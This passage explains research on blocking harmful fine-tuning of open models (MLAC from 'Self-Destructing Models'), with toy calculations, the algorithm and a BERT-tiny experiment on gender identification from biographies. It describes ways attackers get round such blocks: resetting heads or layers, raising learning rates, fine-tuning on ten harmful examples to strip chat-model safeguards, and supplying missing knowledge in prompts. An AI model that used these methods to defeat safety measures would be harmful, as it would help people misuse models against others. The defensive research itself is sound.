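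The change that matters most is in who does the fine-tuning. Someone who uses a MAML model wants it to work and can simply use the learning rate and the number of steps that the developer recommends. MAML succeeds if one convenient procedure works. A blocked model has to make every procedure within the attacker's budget fail. Written out in full, the developer's real aim is

minimise over θ: L_desired(θ) − min over f of L_harmful(f(θ))

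Here f is one of those procedures, and the attacker picks the one that gives the lowest harmful loss. No training program can try them all, so the inner loop samples a few, which may not represent the rest. In the 2018 censoring experiments, the extractor beat the adversary it had trained against but not a new one with the same architecture. An initialization that resists simulated fine-tuning may likewise fail against real fine-tuning.

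### Starting far from the solution

Two toy calculations, which don't model a real network, can illustrate what the outer loop has to find. The first uses a single weight θ and gives the harmful task the loss ½(θ − a)², where a is the weight the attacker wants. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to a. After sixteen steps, 18.5 per cent of the distance remains. The loss is proportional to the square of the distance, so it falls to 3.4 per cent of its starting value.

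Suppose the developer wants the loss to be at least 0.5 after those sixteen steps. The initialization must then be 5.4 units from a, where the loss before fine-tuning is 14.6. If the attacker takes a thousand steps, the same goal requires a starting distance of about 6 × 10⁴⁵ units. An attacker can also raise the learning rate to 1 and reach a exactly in one step from any distance.

The desired task makes even a modest distance from a hard to reach. Let its loss be ½(θ − b)², with b one unit from a. Ordinary training would put the weight at b, where sixteen steps of harmful fine-tuning end at a loss of 0.0172. The reversed objective moves the weight only 0.036 units further from a, which raises the loss to 0.0184. Weighting the harmful loss more heavily moves it further, but at thirty times the weight, the desired task's loss can no longer offset the harmful term. The objective then has no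 minimum, and the outer loop drives θ away without limit, ruining performance on both tasks.

A loss shaped like this bowl slopes downhill everywhere except at the bottom, and the slope gets steeper further from the bottom, so starting further away gives the developer only a little more time.

### Starting on flat ground

The second illustration has two weights, a feature weight u and a head weight w. The model's output is their product, wu, and the correct output is 1, so the loss is ½(1 − wu)². The slope for u is −(1 − wu)w, and the slope for w is −(1 − wu)u. Each slope has the other weight as a factor, so when both weights are close to zero, both slopes are too, and gradient descent barely changes the weights.

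Suppose the outer loop has set both weights to 0.01. This starting point is only 1.4 units from the nearest solution, where both weights are 1, which is much closer than in the first illustration. The table gives the loss during fine-tuning for three attackers. The first keeps these starting weights and uses a learning rate of 0.1, the second raises the rate to 0.5, and the third keeps the rate at 0.1 but resets the head to 1.

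| Steps | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.1, head reset to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.029 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Over an inner loop of sixteen steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the block would look almost perfect. But the two weights grow by about 10 per cent at every step. They start so small that this growth has no visible effect for a long time. Eventually the gradients become large enough to matter, and training escapes after about fifty steps. The starting point is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. Gradient descent that started exactly there, with both weights at zero, would never move, but even a tiny change to the weights would eventually let it escape.

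With the higher learning rate, the attacker escapes within the same sixteen steps. Resetting the head, which raises w from 0.01 to 1, works even faster. The slope for u has w as a factor, so it becomes about a hundred times as steep, and the loss drops from 0.49 to 0.40 in one step. Most attackers would do this even without knowing about the trap, since fine-tuning on a new task usually starts with attaching a new head.

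The same example shows why censoring can fail. When u is exactly zero, the feature carries no information about the harmful task, and any head trained on it alone would learn nothing. But if the attacker also trains u, starting with w at 1, the first step lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, and the perfectly censored feature is no harder to restore than one with a trace of information left.

A trap that survives a new head has to be inside the feature extractor. One can be built there by adding a second feature weight v, so that the output is wuv. With u and v at 0.01 and a new head at 1, the loss's slope in each feature weight is small because the other weight is small, and the loss after sixteen steps at a learning rate of 0.1 is again 0.498. To escape quickly, the attacker now has to raise the learning rate or overwrite part of the extractor. In a real network, overwriting that part may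 also erase some of the pretraining that made the model worth taking.

*Self-Destructing Models* describes the goal in similar terms. The developer looks for weights from which gradient descent easily reaches a good solution to the desired task but gets stuck on the harmful one, either near a saddle point or in a local optimum, a dip from which every small step leads uphill. The same weights can have both properties because each task has its own loss landscape. Henderson and colleagues accept that an attacker can escape by resetting layers, in the extreme case most of the network, but they argue that this destroys much of the value of pretraining, so the attacker needs more resources.

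Whether a block of this kind holds depends on the attacker's resources and the methods they try. It can hold against someone who has a limited number of steps, a narrow range of learning rates and a reason to keep the pretrained layers. In the illustration, relaxing either of the first two limits broke it. A real network has millions of weights and may offer better ways to build such a block.

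## How does meta-learned adversarial censoring work?

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues searched for such a block with an algorithm they called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). MLAC simultaneously trains the model the developer intends to release and a simulated attacker that works against it. In every round, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task, and it gets better at this as training continues.

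### Who trains to do what

The developer starts with a pretrained model consisting of a feature extractor with weights θ and a head w_d for the desired task. Suppose the desired task is flagging urgent emails for the veterinary practice, and the harmful task is finding posts by people who oppose the government. MLAC needs labelled examples for both tasks. *Self-Destructing Models* warns that a dataset for the harmful task is itself a risk, and that compiling it may harm the people labelling it.

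The developer also chooses the number of inner steps, K, and three learning rates for the outer loop (η, η_h and η_d). The last input is a set of fine-tuning procedures that stand in for those a real attacker might use.

Before the first round, MLAC copies θ into θ̃, the weights that will become the blocked model. It also gives the simulated attacker its own head, w_h, and its own learning rate, α_h. Both change during training, and the algorithm groups them as φ.

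| Part | Side | What its updates aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor, θ̃ | Developer | Low desired loss, and high harmful loss after fine-tuning |
| Desired-task head, w_d | Developer | Low desired loss |
| Harmful-task head, w_h | Attacker | Low harmful loss after fine-tuning |
| Inner learning rate, α_h | Attacker | Low harmful loss after fine-tuning |

### One round of training

Each round starts by drawing a fine-tuning procedure from the set. The set could be varied, but Mitchell and colleagues limited it to ordinary fine-tuning with near-optimal settings, such as K steps of Adam at the learning rate α_h. Adam is a common form of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size using a running record of its recent gradients.

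MLAC then draws one batch of emails for the desired task, one batch of posts for each inner step, and one more batch of posts, b_h, that the inner loop doesn't train on.

The inner loop attaches w_h to the extractor and fine-tunes both on the posts. It keeps the result of every step, so it ends with K fine-tuned models, from θ_1 with its head to θ_K with its head. MLAC computes the harmful loss of each one on the held-out batch:

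ℓ_k^h = L_h(model after k steps, b_h), for k = 1 to K

MLAC computes the desired loss, ℓ^d, by running the emails through the current extractor θ̃ and the head w_d. (The printed algorithm has θ instead of θ̃, which is probably a mistake, since θ stands for the original weights, which never change.) MLAC doesn't simulate fine-tuning for this loss, so it trains the model to perform the desired task as released, but does nothing directly to keep it easy to fine-tune for that task or any other.

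Three updates complete the round:

θ̃ ← θ̃ − η ∇_θ̃ (ℓ^d − (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_k^h)

φ ← φ − η_h ∇_φ (1/K) Σ_k ℓ_k^h

w_d ← w_d − η_d ∇_{w_d} ℓ^d

The average harmful loss appears in the first two lines with opposite signs, so gradient descent on the extractor raises it, while gradient descent on the attacker's head and learning rate lowers it. Both gradients are meta-gradients. The program then discards the K fine-tuned models and begins the next round with the new θ̃, φ and w_d. Mitchell and colleagues also used Adam for these three updates, instead of the plain gradient descent written here.

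A toy model with one feature weight u and one attacker's head weight w shows how the two sides work against each other. The input is either 1 or −1, the harmful label is its sign, and the model multiplies the input by wu to get a score. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−wu)). In this example, u and w both start at 1, α_h is 0.5, the inner loop takes a single step of plain gradient descent, and there is no desired task.

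Fine-tuning lowers the harmful loss from 0.313 to 0.244. The derivatives of the loss after fine-tuning with respect to the starting values are −0.230 for u, −0.230 for w and −0.132 for α_h, so increasing any of them would help the attacker. If the outer learning rates are 0.1, the attacker's update raises w to 1.023 and α_h to 0.513, while the developer's update lowers u to 0.977. The updates to u and w are equal in size and opposite in sign. In a full run, the desired task would also affect the extractor's update.

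### Why the attacker gets a trained head

A real attacker would normally start with a random head, but MLAC trains one because the inner loop is short. A random head would use most of its few steps learning which features matter, and the attack might fail even on an ordinary pretrained extractor. The outer loop would then get little guidance about what to change. Edwards and Storkey had the same difficulty with poor adversaries in censoring. They experimented with pausing the extractor's updates whenever the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60 per cent, which sometimes improved the results.

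Starting from a random head can also damage the extractor. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains that the extractor's gradient depends on the current head, so a head that is far from a good one moves the extractor in unhelpful directions and distorts the pretrained features. It proposes training the head alone first and then fine-tuning everything. The proof covers only a simple setting in which the pretrained features are already perfect, but the reasoning carries over to MLAC, where a simulated attacker with a good head can use its K steps to improve the extractor instead of damaging it.

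MLAC gets such a head by keeping w_h from round to round. It discards the inner loop's changes to the head along with the fine-tuned copies but keeps the outer update to w_h, so each attack starts from a head that all the earlier rounds have improved.

This also keeps the extractor from looking safe just because the head weight is tiny. In the flat-ground example of the previous section, much of the block came from such a weight, and anyone could avoid it by attaching a new head. Under MLAC, the head for the harmful task is trained to help the attacker. If a larger head weight would make the attack work better, the second update raises it, so the extractor's resistance has to come from something else.

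Every simulated attack in a given round of MLAC starts from the same well-trained head, w_h, and the censoring experiments of 2018 had shown that defeating one adversary can prove little. MLAC's attacker is harder to fool because it also retrains the extractor, but an attacker with a different head would follow a different path through the weights, which MLAC may never have simulated.

The trained learning rate serves a similar purpose. If α_h were fixed, the extractor could learn weights on which fine-tuning fails at that rate but works at twice the rate. MLAC therefore adjusts the rate in whatever direction helps the attacker. Mitchell and colleagues cite *Meta-SGD* (2017) among their predecessors, which extended MAML by training a separate rate for every weight, along with the starting weights, so that a network could learn a new task faster. According to *How to train your MAML* (Antoniou,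 Edwards and Storkey, 2018), this effectively doubles the number of parameters. MLAC trains a single rate, which adds only one parameter but gives the attacker less freedom. That rate is also trained for K steps, so an attacker who runs hundreds may do better with a different one.

### Why every inner step counts

MLAC averages the loss on the harmful task over all K steps of the inner loop, whereas MAML, as Finn and colleagues described it, uses only the loss after the final step. *Self-Destructing Models* doesn't give a reason for the averaging, but there are two good ones.

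The technical reason comes from Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey, the last two of whom also worked on adversarial censoring. They found MAML unstable, with two of three runs becoming erratic in one comparison. To compute a meta-gradient, the program has to carry the gradient backwards from the last inner step to the first, through a copy of the whole network at each step. The repeated multiplication can make the gradient explode or shrink to almost nothing. When the loss after every step counts, each set of intermediate weights also gets a gradient directly from its own loss, without passing back through the later steps. In the same comparison, all three runs of their modified version, which combined this change with several others, converged quickly.

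The other reason is that the attacker can save the model after every step and keep the best version. A model that resisted only at step K would be no use to the developer if the version from step K − 3 worked well for the attacker.

However, averaging the harmful loss over the inner steps can reward delaying an attack as much as preventing it. Suppose the loss over four steps is 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.30 from one initialization, and 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54 from another. The averages are 0.593 and 0.570, so the first initialization scores better under MLAC, even though an attacker who completes all four steps reaches a much lower loss from it.

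Antoniou and colleagues found that weighting the steps' losses equally throughout training could make the final loss worse than with ordinary MAML, so they gradually shifted the weight towards the later steps. MLAC's printed algorithm keeps the weights equal throughout.

### Calibration

To prevent the flipped labels described in the previous section, MLAC applies the best simple correction to a fine-tuned model's answers before scoring it, which gives the simulated attacker one more advantage. *Self-Destructing Models* calls this step calibration, or head adjustment.

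The correction works on logits, the raw scores that a classifier produces before softmax converts them into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so only the gap between two logits matters. If the logit for the correct label is −1.1 and the logit for the wrong one is 1.1, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, and the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Multiplying both logits by −1 swaps them, which raises the correct label's probability to 0.9 and lowers the loss to 0.105.

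MLAC does this with a linear map W, whose entries must lie between −1 and 1. After each inner step k, it looks for the W that makes the correct labels of the held-out batch as probable as possible:

W_k = the W that minimises L_h(W applied to the logits after k steps, b_h), with −1 ≤ W ≤ 1

It then records the loss with W_k in place, and the updates use this corrected loss as ℓ_k^h. At each inner step, it fits a separate correction and scores it on the same batch used for fitting.

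The paper doesn't specify the shape of W. The table is based on the assumptions that W is a single number multiplying both logits, that the two labels are equally common, and that any mistakes are split evenly between them.

| Probability given to the correct label | Loss without calibration | Best W | Loss with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every post | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 on every post | 0.693 | Any value | 0.693 |
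| 0.9 on half the posts, 0.1 on the rest | 1.204 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 on every post | 2.303 | −1 | 0.105 |

Without calibration, the outer loop would favour the last row over the first, even though both are equally useful to an attacker. Calibration gives the two rows the same score. If W is a full two-by-two matrix, it can also double the gap between the logits, which would reduce the loss in both rows to about 0.012.

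The figure of 0.693 is a ceiling for any two-label task, and it follows from the limits on W. Setting every entry to zero is always allowed. Both logits then become zero, softmax gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss on every post is −ln ½. The fitted W minimises the loss on that batch, so it can't do worse than this:

ℓ_k^h ≤ L_h(W = 0) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The argument depends on fitting and scoring W on the same batch, because a correction fitted on one batch and scored on another could do worse than zero.

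*Self-Destructing Models* presents calibration as a remedy for flipped labels and does not mention the ceiling. Without the ceiling, the outer loop could improve the reversed objective without limit by making a failed attack fail more badly. The ceiling limits the harmful term to 0.693, so a change that raises the desired loss by more than that cannot improve the overall objective.

Wang and colleagues had capped a similar loss at 10. A cap stops the loss from growing, but the loss is still highest when the network is wrong with near certainty. With calibration, the loss is highest when the model's answers contain no information that a linear correction could use. When the best W is zero, a small change in the logits doesn't affect the corrected loss, so the harmful term gives the extractor no gradient. On a finite batch the best W is rarely exactly zero, but the gradient should shrink as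 W approaches zero.

The two-weight toy model behaves this way. With w held at 1, uncalibrated training drives u through zero into negative values, where the labels flip. At u = −1, the loss before any fine-tuning is 1.313. Calibration lowers it to 0.313, the same as at u = 1, so the outer loop no longer gains anything by moving u below zero.

A linear correction can flip a model's answers, but only for every post at once. For example, a model might be right about every long post and wrong about every short one. If half the batch is long posts and half is short, with balanced labels in each half, the best W is zero and the loss is 0.693, the same as if the model gave both labels equal probability. An attacker who noticed the pattern could still recover every label by flipping the answers for short posts. MLAC relies on the inner loop to expose such patterns, which it can do only if a few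 steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo them.

The same reasoning gives a ceiling of ln C for a task with C labels. The ceiling is 3.3 for 28 labels, but 10.8 for a language model that chooses its next word or word piece from 50,000 options. Later work on such models limited the loss by clamping it instead.

Finding W is a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a merely local optimum. Training must also pass gradients through this step, so MLAC uses software from *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal and Amos, 2019), which embeds a convex problem as a layer in a neural network and computes how the solution changes with the inputs.

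### With no inner steps, MLAC becomes censoring

Read literally, the formula would divide by zero when K is zero, so the harmful loss must mean the loss of the current extractor with the current attacker's head. The learning rate α_h drops out because there is no inner step. Without calibration, the remaining updates are the gradient-reversal updates given earlier for adversarial censoring, with the factor λ set to 1. Mitchell and colleagues point out this equivalence, which let them test what the inner loop contributed by changing K.

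In the toy model, calibrated censoring stops at u = 0, where the feature carries no information and the harmful loss is at its ceiling of 0.693. If an attacker with w = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5 then takes one step, u rises to 0.25 and the loss falls to 0.576. MLAC with K = 1 measures the loss after that step, so it keeps changing u. When u reaches about −0.285, the attacker's step brings it almost exactly to zero, and the loss after the step is back at 0.693.

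This blocks one step at one learning rate. A second step lowers the loss to 0.593, and a higher rate would have a similar effect in a single step. With larger K, the outer loop has to account for the later steps too, and training α_h lets the attacker's side search for a rate that works. But the developer can adjust only one weight in this toy example, and it can't stop every attack. A real extractor has far more weights, so MLAC can search for a better defense than a carefully chosen start in the wrong direction.

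### Computing the meta-gradient

Meta-gradients are difficult to compute with standard deep-learning software, which overwrites a model's weights at every training step to save memory. The calculation requires the weights from every step, along with a record of how each set was computed from the last.

Mitchell and colleagues used *higher*, a PyTorch library that *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues, 2019) introduced for this purpose. It alters a model while the program is running so that the model computes with weights the program supplies instead of its stored ones. It also replaces the usual optimizers with versions that keep the old weights and record each update as an ordinary calculation. PyTorch can then compute how the loss after K steps depends on the initial weights, the head and the learning rate.

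MLAC's simulated attacker uses Adam, which many earlier meta-learning programs could not have simulated because they supported only plain gradient descent in the inner loop. Adam keeps a running record of past gradients, which also depends on the weights, so the meta-gradient has to include that dependence.

Grefenstette and colleagues showed that learning rates can be trained in this way. They gave an image classifier 299 rates, one for each group of weights, and adjusted them after every pass through the data by simulating 15 steps of training. The classifier approached its best accuracy sooner than it did with a schedule set by hand. The same calculation is used for α_h, although α_h works against the developer's goal and their rates served the goal of the training.

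The method also needs a lot of memory, because the program must hold the weights and intermediate results of all K steps until the backward pass finishes. Keeping the inner loop short saves memory, but a real attacker has no reason to stop after so few steps.

### Where the weights should end up

*Self-Destructing Models* illustrates the aim with a sketch of two loss curves, one for the desired task and one for the harmful task, drawn over the same range of weights. Gradient descent from an ordinary pretrained model easily reaches the lowest point of each curve. MLAC is supposed to move the model to a starting point from which descent still easily reaches the lowest point of the desired task's curve, but is likely to end in a shallow local minimum on the harmful task's curve.

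The sketch is an intuition about what successful training would find, but the algorithm doesn't test for it. MLAC uses only the losses after each of K steps, so it can't distinguish a real dip from a saddle point or a long, nearly flat slope if each would stall the simulated attacker for that long. The difference matters for an attacker who takes a thousand steps, because only the dip would still trap them, and even then a larger learning rate might let them escape.

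The Stanford group argues that an attacker who resets layers sacrifices pretraining. This is true of an attacker who resets the whole network, but the argument doesn't address smaller resets. An attacker might reset one or two layers, lose a little of the pretraining and escape the block completely. MLAC never simulates a reset. Each inner loop starts with every layer of the extractor as the developer left it, so nothing in training pushes the block to spread through many layers, where removing it would sacrifice the most pretraining.

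## What did the BERT-tiny experiment do and find?

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on one small language model, BERT-tiny, and one collection of online biographies. They trained the model to identify a person's profession while making it hard to fine-tune to identify the person's gender. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the model on small sets of biographies labelled by gender and compared its accuracy with that of a network that started from random weights.

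### Measuring a head start

A blocked model should give an attacker no advantage over starting from scratch, so *Self-Destructing Models* defines success as a difference between the two starting points. For an attacker with little data, the measure is few-shot performance improvement:

E_data^n(θ) = M(max over f of f(θ, D_n)) − M(max over f of f(θ_r, D_n))

The formula is the attacker's best score starting from the released weights minus the best score starting from random weights. D_n is a set of n labelled examples, θ is the released model's weights and θ_r is random weights. Each f is a fine-tuning procedure within the attacker's budget, and f(θ, D_n) is the model it produces. M is a score such as accuracy, where higher is better.

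In the earlier dissident detector example, the ordinary pretrained network's improvement is 20 percentage points. Ideally, a blocked model's improvement is zero or below. A value below zero gives the developer no extra protection, because an attacker can always discard the released weights and start with random ones.

The workshop paper prints "min" where the formula above has "max". Taken literally, "min" would compare the attacker's worst attempts. Since a badly chosen learning rate can ruin fine-tuning from any starting point, even an ordinary pretrained model might show no improvement and count as perfectly blocked. The paper describes an attacker who searches for the procedure that works best, which shows that "max" was intended.

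Mitchell and colleagues also define an average of this improvement over several dataset sizes. The separate results for each size are more informative, because differences in opposite directions can cancel in the average. For example, if a blocked model beats a random network by six points with 20 examples and loses to it by six points with 200, the average difference is zero, but an attacker with 20 examples still benefits from starting with the blocked model.

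For an attacker with plenty of data, the measure is the computation that the pretrained model saves:

E_compute^p(θ) = C(F, θ_r, p) − C(F, θ, p)

Here p is the score the attacker wants, F is the set of procedures available, and C is the effort of trying them until one reaches p, which could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, settings tried or hours. Suppose a random network needs 4,000 steps to reach 75 per cent accuracy and a pretrained one needs 500. The pretrained model saves 3,500 steps, and blocking is meant to reduce that saving to zero for the harmful task while preserving it for desired ones.

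Mitchell and colleagues measured only the effect on attackers with little data and left the computing measure to future work.

### The biographies

The data came from research on fairness in hiring. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether software that infers people's occupations from their online biographies treats men and women differently, and found that it did. One classifier recognised 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones.

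The dataset contains 397,340 English biographies across 28 occupations. They were found by searching 16 large snapshots of the web, made between 2014 and 2018, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The biographies range from 18 to 194 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a median of 72. Professors account for 118,400 of them and rappers for only 1,406, so a program that always answered "professor" would be right about 30 per cent of the time. The opening sentence states the occupation, so the classifier sees only the rest of the text.

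Most of these biographies are in the third person, so De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. They acknowledge that the two labels leave out people who are neither men nor women.

Every biography is labeled with a profession and a gender, so the dataset provides both a desired task and a harmful one for the experiment. Mitchell and colleagues chose gender mainly as a demonstration, but they also describe a realistic danger. A government could use the same kind of classifier to find people by religion, sexual orientation, or another trait closely tied to identity.

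Mitchell and colleagues replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" because "he" and "she" made gender too easy to identify. With those pronouns in the text, a randomly initialised network learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from only ten examples. Pretraining could add less than ten percentage points, which would have left almost no benefit for a block to remove.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had already tried something similar. They deleted pronouns, first names and titles such as "Mrs", then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used 42,000 biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so a classifier that guessed or relied only on occupation would be about 50 per cent accurate. The trained classifiers reached 65.5 and 68.2 per cent accuracy. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" still carried information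 about gender.

The Stanford procedure, as *Self-Destructing Models* describes it, replaced only the pronouns, so first names may have remained. Replacing the pronouns turned an easy task into one where general knowledge of language helps, which favours a pretrained network. A randomly initialised network trained on 20 biographies can learn about clues such as "husband" or "Nancy" only if those words appear in the 20, whereas a pretrained network has probably processed both many times alongside "she" and "her".

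Profession is also correlated with gender. In the dataset's test portion, 14.6 per cent of surgeons are women, so a program that recognises a surgeon can answer "man" and be right about 85 per cent of the time. If the Stanford samples kept these proportions, no model could identify professions well without also carrying some information about gender. A random network can learn the same associations from labelled examples, so its accuracy is a more sensible target than chance.

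### The model

BERT is a language model from Google that learns by predicting words hidden from a passage. In *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019) pretrained 24 smaller versions for use where memory and time are limited. The smallest, BERT-tiny, has two layers, represents each token with 128 numbers and contains 4.4 million weights. The standard BERT-base has 12 layers, uses 768 numbers per token and contains 110.1 million weights, about 25 times as many as BERT-tiny.

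BERT-tiny's two layers hold only about 0.4 million of its roughly 4.4 million weights. This estimate comes from Turc and colleagues' figures for deeper models of the same width, in which each additional pair of layers adds about 0.4 million weights. Most of BERT-tiny's other weights are in the table that converts tokens into numbers.

Turc and colleagues found that pretraining still helps models much smaller than usual. The blocking experiment depended on this being true of BERT-tiny, because if the pretrained model had been no better than a randomly initialized one, there would have been no advantage to remove.

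Mitchell and colleagues chose such a small model to reduce computation. With 16 inner steps, MLAC has to store 16 successive sets of weights until it has computed the meta-gradient. That is about 70 million numbers for BERT-tiny but would be about 1.8 billion for BERT-base, not counting the intermediate results of each step.

### The attack

Mitchell and colleagues divided the biographies into training, validation and evaluation sets, then ran MLAC on the training set for 50,000 rounds. Each round had 16 inner steps, so producing one blocked model took 800,000 simulated fine-tuning steps.

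The attacker's examples came from the validation set, which MLAC had not trained on. Mitchell and colleagues drew samples of 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies to represent attackers with different amounts of data. For each sample, they ran 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings:

- the learning rate
- the batch size, which is the number of biographies used in each step
- the maximum number of steps, up to 1,000
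- whether to freeze some of the model's intermediate layers

A search program chose the settings with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a method that favors settings similar to the successful ones, based on the results of earlier trials. This is a much better attack than a single run with default settings, where a poor learning rate could make a weak block look strong.

The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage. Someone with only 20 labelled biographies would have to use some of them to choose among the 50 trials. Mitchell and colleagues let the search use the entire evaluation set, so the attacker could pick the settings that actually worked best on new biographies. They call this a conservative assumption that heavily favours the attacker. The advantage raises the accuracy an attacker can reach from any starting point, including random weights, so its effect on the difference between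 two starting points is less certain.

They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and samples, for a total of 300 fine-tuning trials per model at each dataset size, or 1,200 per model overall. From these repetitions they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval, which reflects how much the result depends on the attacker's sample and random seed. They didn't retrain the blocked model for each repetition, so the interval doesn't show how much the block would change if MLAC were run again.

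In the main comparison, the attacker started from five different sets of weights:

| Starting weights | Reason for including them |
|---|---|
| Random | Show what the attacker can do without pretraining |
| Ordinary BERT-tiny | Show the full benefit of pretraining |
| BERT-tiny fine-tuned on professions | Show whether specialising in the desired task is enough to block the harmful one |
| BERT-tiny after adversarial censoring | Show what blocking achieves without simulated fine-tuning |
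| BERT-tiny after MLAC | Test the new method |

### Gender accuracy after the attack

MLAC removed nearly all of the advantage an attacker gets from starting with a pretrained model. At all four dataset sizes, fine-tuning the blocked model gave almost the same accuracy at identifying gender as fine-tuning a randomly initialized network. Few-shot performance improvement was therefore close to zero, which Mitchell and colleagues had set as their ideal.

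The paper presents the results as plots, without a table of accuracies. The vertical axis is labelled from 55 to 80 per cent, so the differences between the starting points are probably no more than about 25 percentage points. An attacker could still use the blocked model to identify gender as well as with a randomly initialised network, but had little reason to download it.

Adversarial censoring had no visible effect on how useful the model was for identifying gender after fine-tuning. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had already recovered some censored information without changing the feature extractor, and here the attacker could retrain the extractor too. The result is consistent with the earlier toy model, in which one step of such retraining began to restore a perfectly censored feature.

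The experiment tested only one version of censoring, however. The method is sensitive to the balance between the desired task and the adversary, and later techniques had removed demographic information more thoroughly. The comparison is good evidence that the basic 2015 method doesn't survive fine-tuning, but a better-tuned or newer version might have slowed the attacker down.

MLAC spends 50,000 rounds training on professions as well as resisting the harmful task. Long training on one task might make a model less adaptable to others, and in that case part of the block would have nothing to do with meta-learning. The model fine-tuned on professions could help check this, but the workshop paper's written results don't discuss how it did. The evidence that simulated fine-tuning made the difference comes more from what happened when Mitchell and colleagues varied the number of inner steps.

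Henderson described the result cautiously in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article for a general audience written for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. He wrote that the experiment took place in "a constrained setting", called the field "extremely nascent", and said that meta-learning "may prove to be a useful mechanism". One experiment of this size can't support a much stronger claim.

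### Changing the number of inner steps

Mitchell and colleagues trained versions of MLAC with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps. With 16 steps, the attacker's accuracy was close to that of a random network. They conclude from the comparison that the length of the inner loop is vital and that blocking requires meta-learning.

The comparison between versions of MLAC with different numbers of steps is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the versions share the same model, tasks and number of rounds. With zero steps, MLAC amounts to adversarial censoring, and only the 16-step version produced a block close to the ideal.

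The versions also differed in how much data they used. MLAC draws a batch of gender-labelled biographies for every inner step and one more for scoring, so over 50,000 rounds the 16-step version used 850,000 batches, while the zero-step version used 50,000. Some of the improvement might come from the additional data and computation. That seems unlikely to explain most of it, because even with more data, censoring would not measure what happens after the extractor changes. Training a zero-step version for 17 times as many rounds would have settled the question.

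The block also lasted against real attackers, who could take up to 1,000 steps, more than 60 times as many as the inner loop had simulated. In the earlier illustration, longer runs and higher learning rates both broke the flat-ground block. Mitchell and colleagues' search covered both, so a block that worked only against short runs or one particular learning rate should have failed.

This is more surprising than Finn and Levine's finding that MAML's benefits can last for more steps than its inner loop used, because here the additional steps worked against the goal of the meta-training. But if an attacker has few examples, the model may learn everything useful from them long before the last step. With 20 biographies in each batch, 1,000 steps pass through a set of 200 biographies a hundred times, and the later passes may do little except make the model memorise them.

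### Calibration made a small difference

Mitchell and colleagues also trained models with and without calibration, the correction for flipped labels. They report that calibration "may mildly improve blocking on average" when they pool the results for all the inner-loop lengths.

Calibration's small average benefit is harder to interpret because it pools versions with different numbers of inner steps. It could reflect a useful correction in one version and almost none in another. Calibration might have helped mainly with zero inner steps, where the simulated attacker cannot undo flipped labels by fine-tuning. With 16 steps, the attacker can correct the labels by changing the head. In either case, calibration contributed much less than the inner loop.

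### Profession accuracy

A block is useful only if the model can still do its intended job, which here was identifying professions. The experiment compared the blocked model's performance on this task with that of an ordinary pretrained BERT-tiny and a random network. Even the most strongly blocked model did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny, and its results varied little between runs.

The blocked model had far more practice at identifying professions, so its higher score doesn't mean that blocking gender made it better at the task. MLAC had trained it on profession labels in each of 50,000 rounds, while the ordinary BERT-tiny had to learn the task from a small sample. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result expected. They used separate biographies for the final tuning and evaluation, so the blocked model couldn't have scored well just by memorising its training examples.

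The comparison shows that MLAC didn't block gender identification by ruining the whole network. It is weaker evidence that blocking did no harm, because the gain from the additional training could hide a small loss of profession accuracy. Detecting such a loss would require comparing the blocked model with one trained for as long to identify professions but not trained against gender.

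## What could that experiment not show about larger language models?

In the experiment, BERT-tiny only sorted biographies, whereas many open-weight language models have billions of weights and write text. Mitchell and colleagues called their work "only a first step" and named four next steps: scaling up to larger models, testing the block on related datasets that MLAC hadn't trained on, using stronger attackers, and checking that people could still fine-tune a blocked model for desired tasks. These cover much of what the experiment left open, but they don't include testing the block on a model that writes text.

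### Sorting text and writing it

The attacker in the experiment had to attach a new two-label head and train it. A model that writes text already has the final layer it needs and may already be capable of the harmful behaviour, in which case the attacker only has to bring it out. Henderson's article for Stanford HAI describes how he and other researchers overrode many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat with ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The smallest sample in the BERT-tiny experiment had twice as many examples.

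Average accuracy is also a poor measure of failure when a model generates text. A gender classifier that is right 51 per cent of the time is useless, because nobody can tell which answers are right. But a model that writes working malicious code once in a hundred attempts is still useful to an attacker, who can generate a hundred programs, run them all and keep the one that works.

Some attacks on a text generator don't involve fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment with a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats. It could still answer questions about them when its prompt included a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Simulated fine-tuning does not prepare a model for attacks that supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

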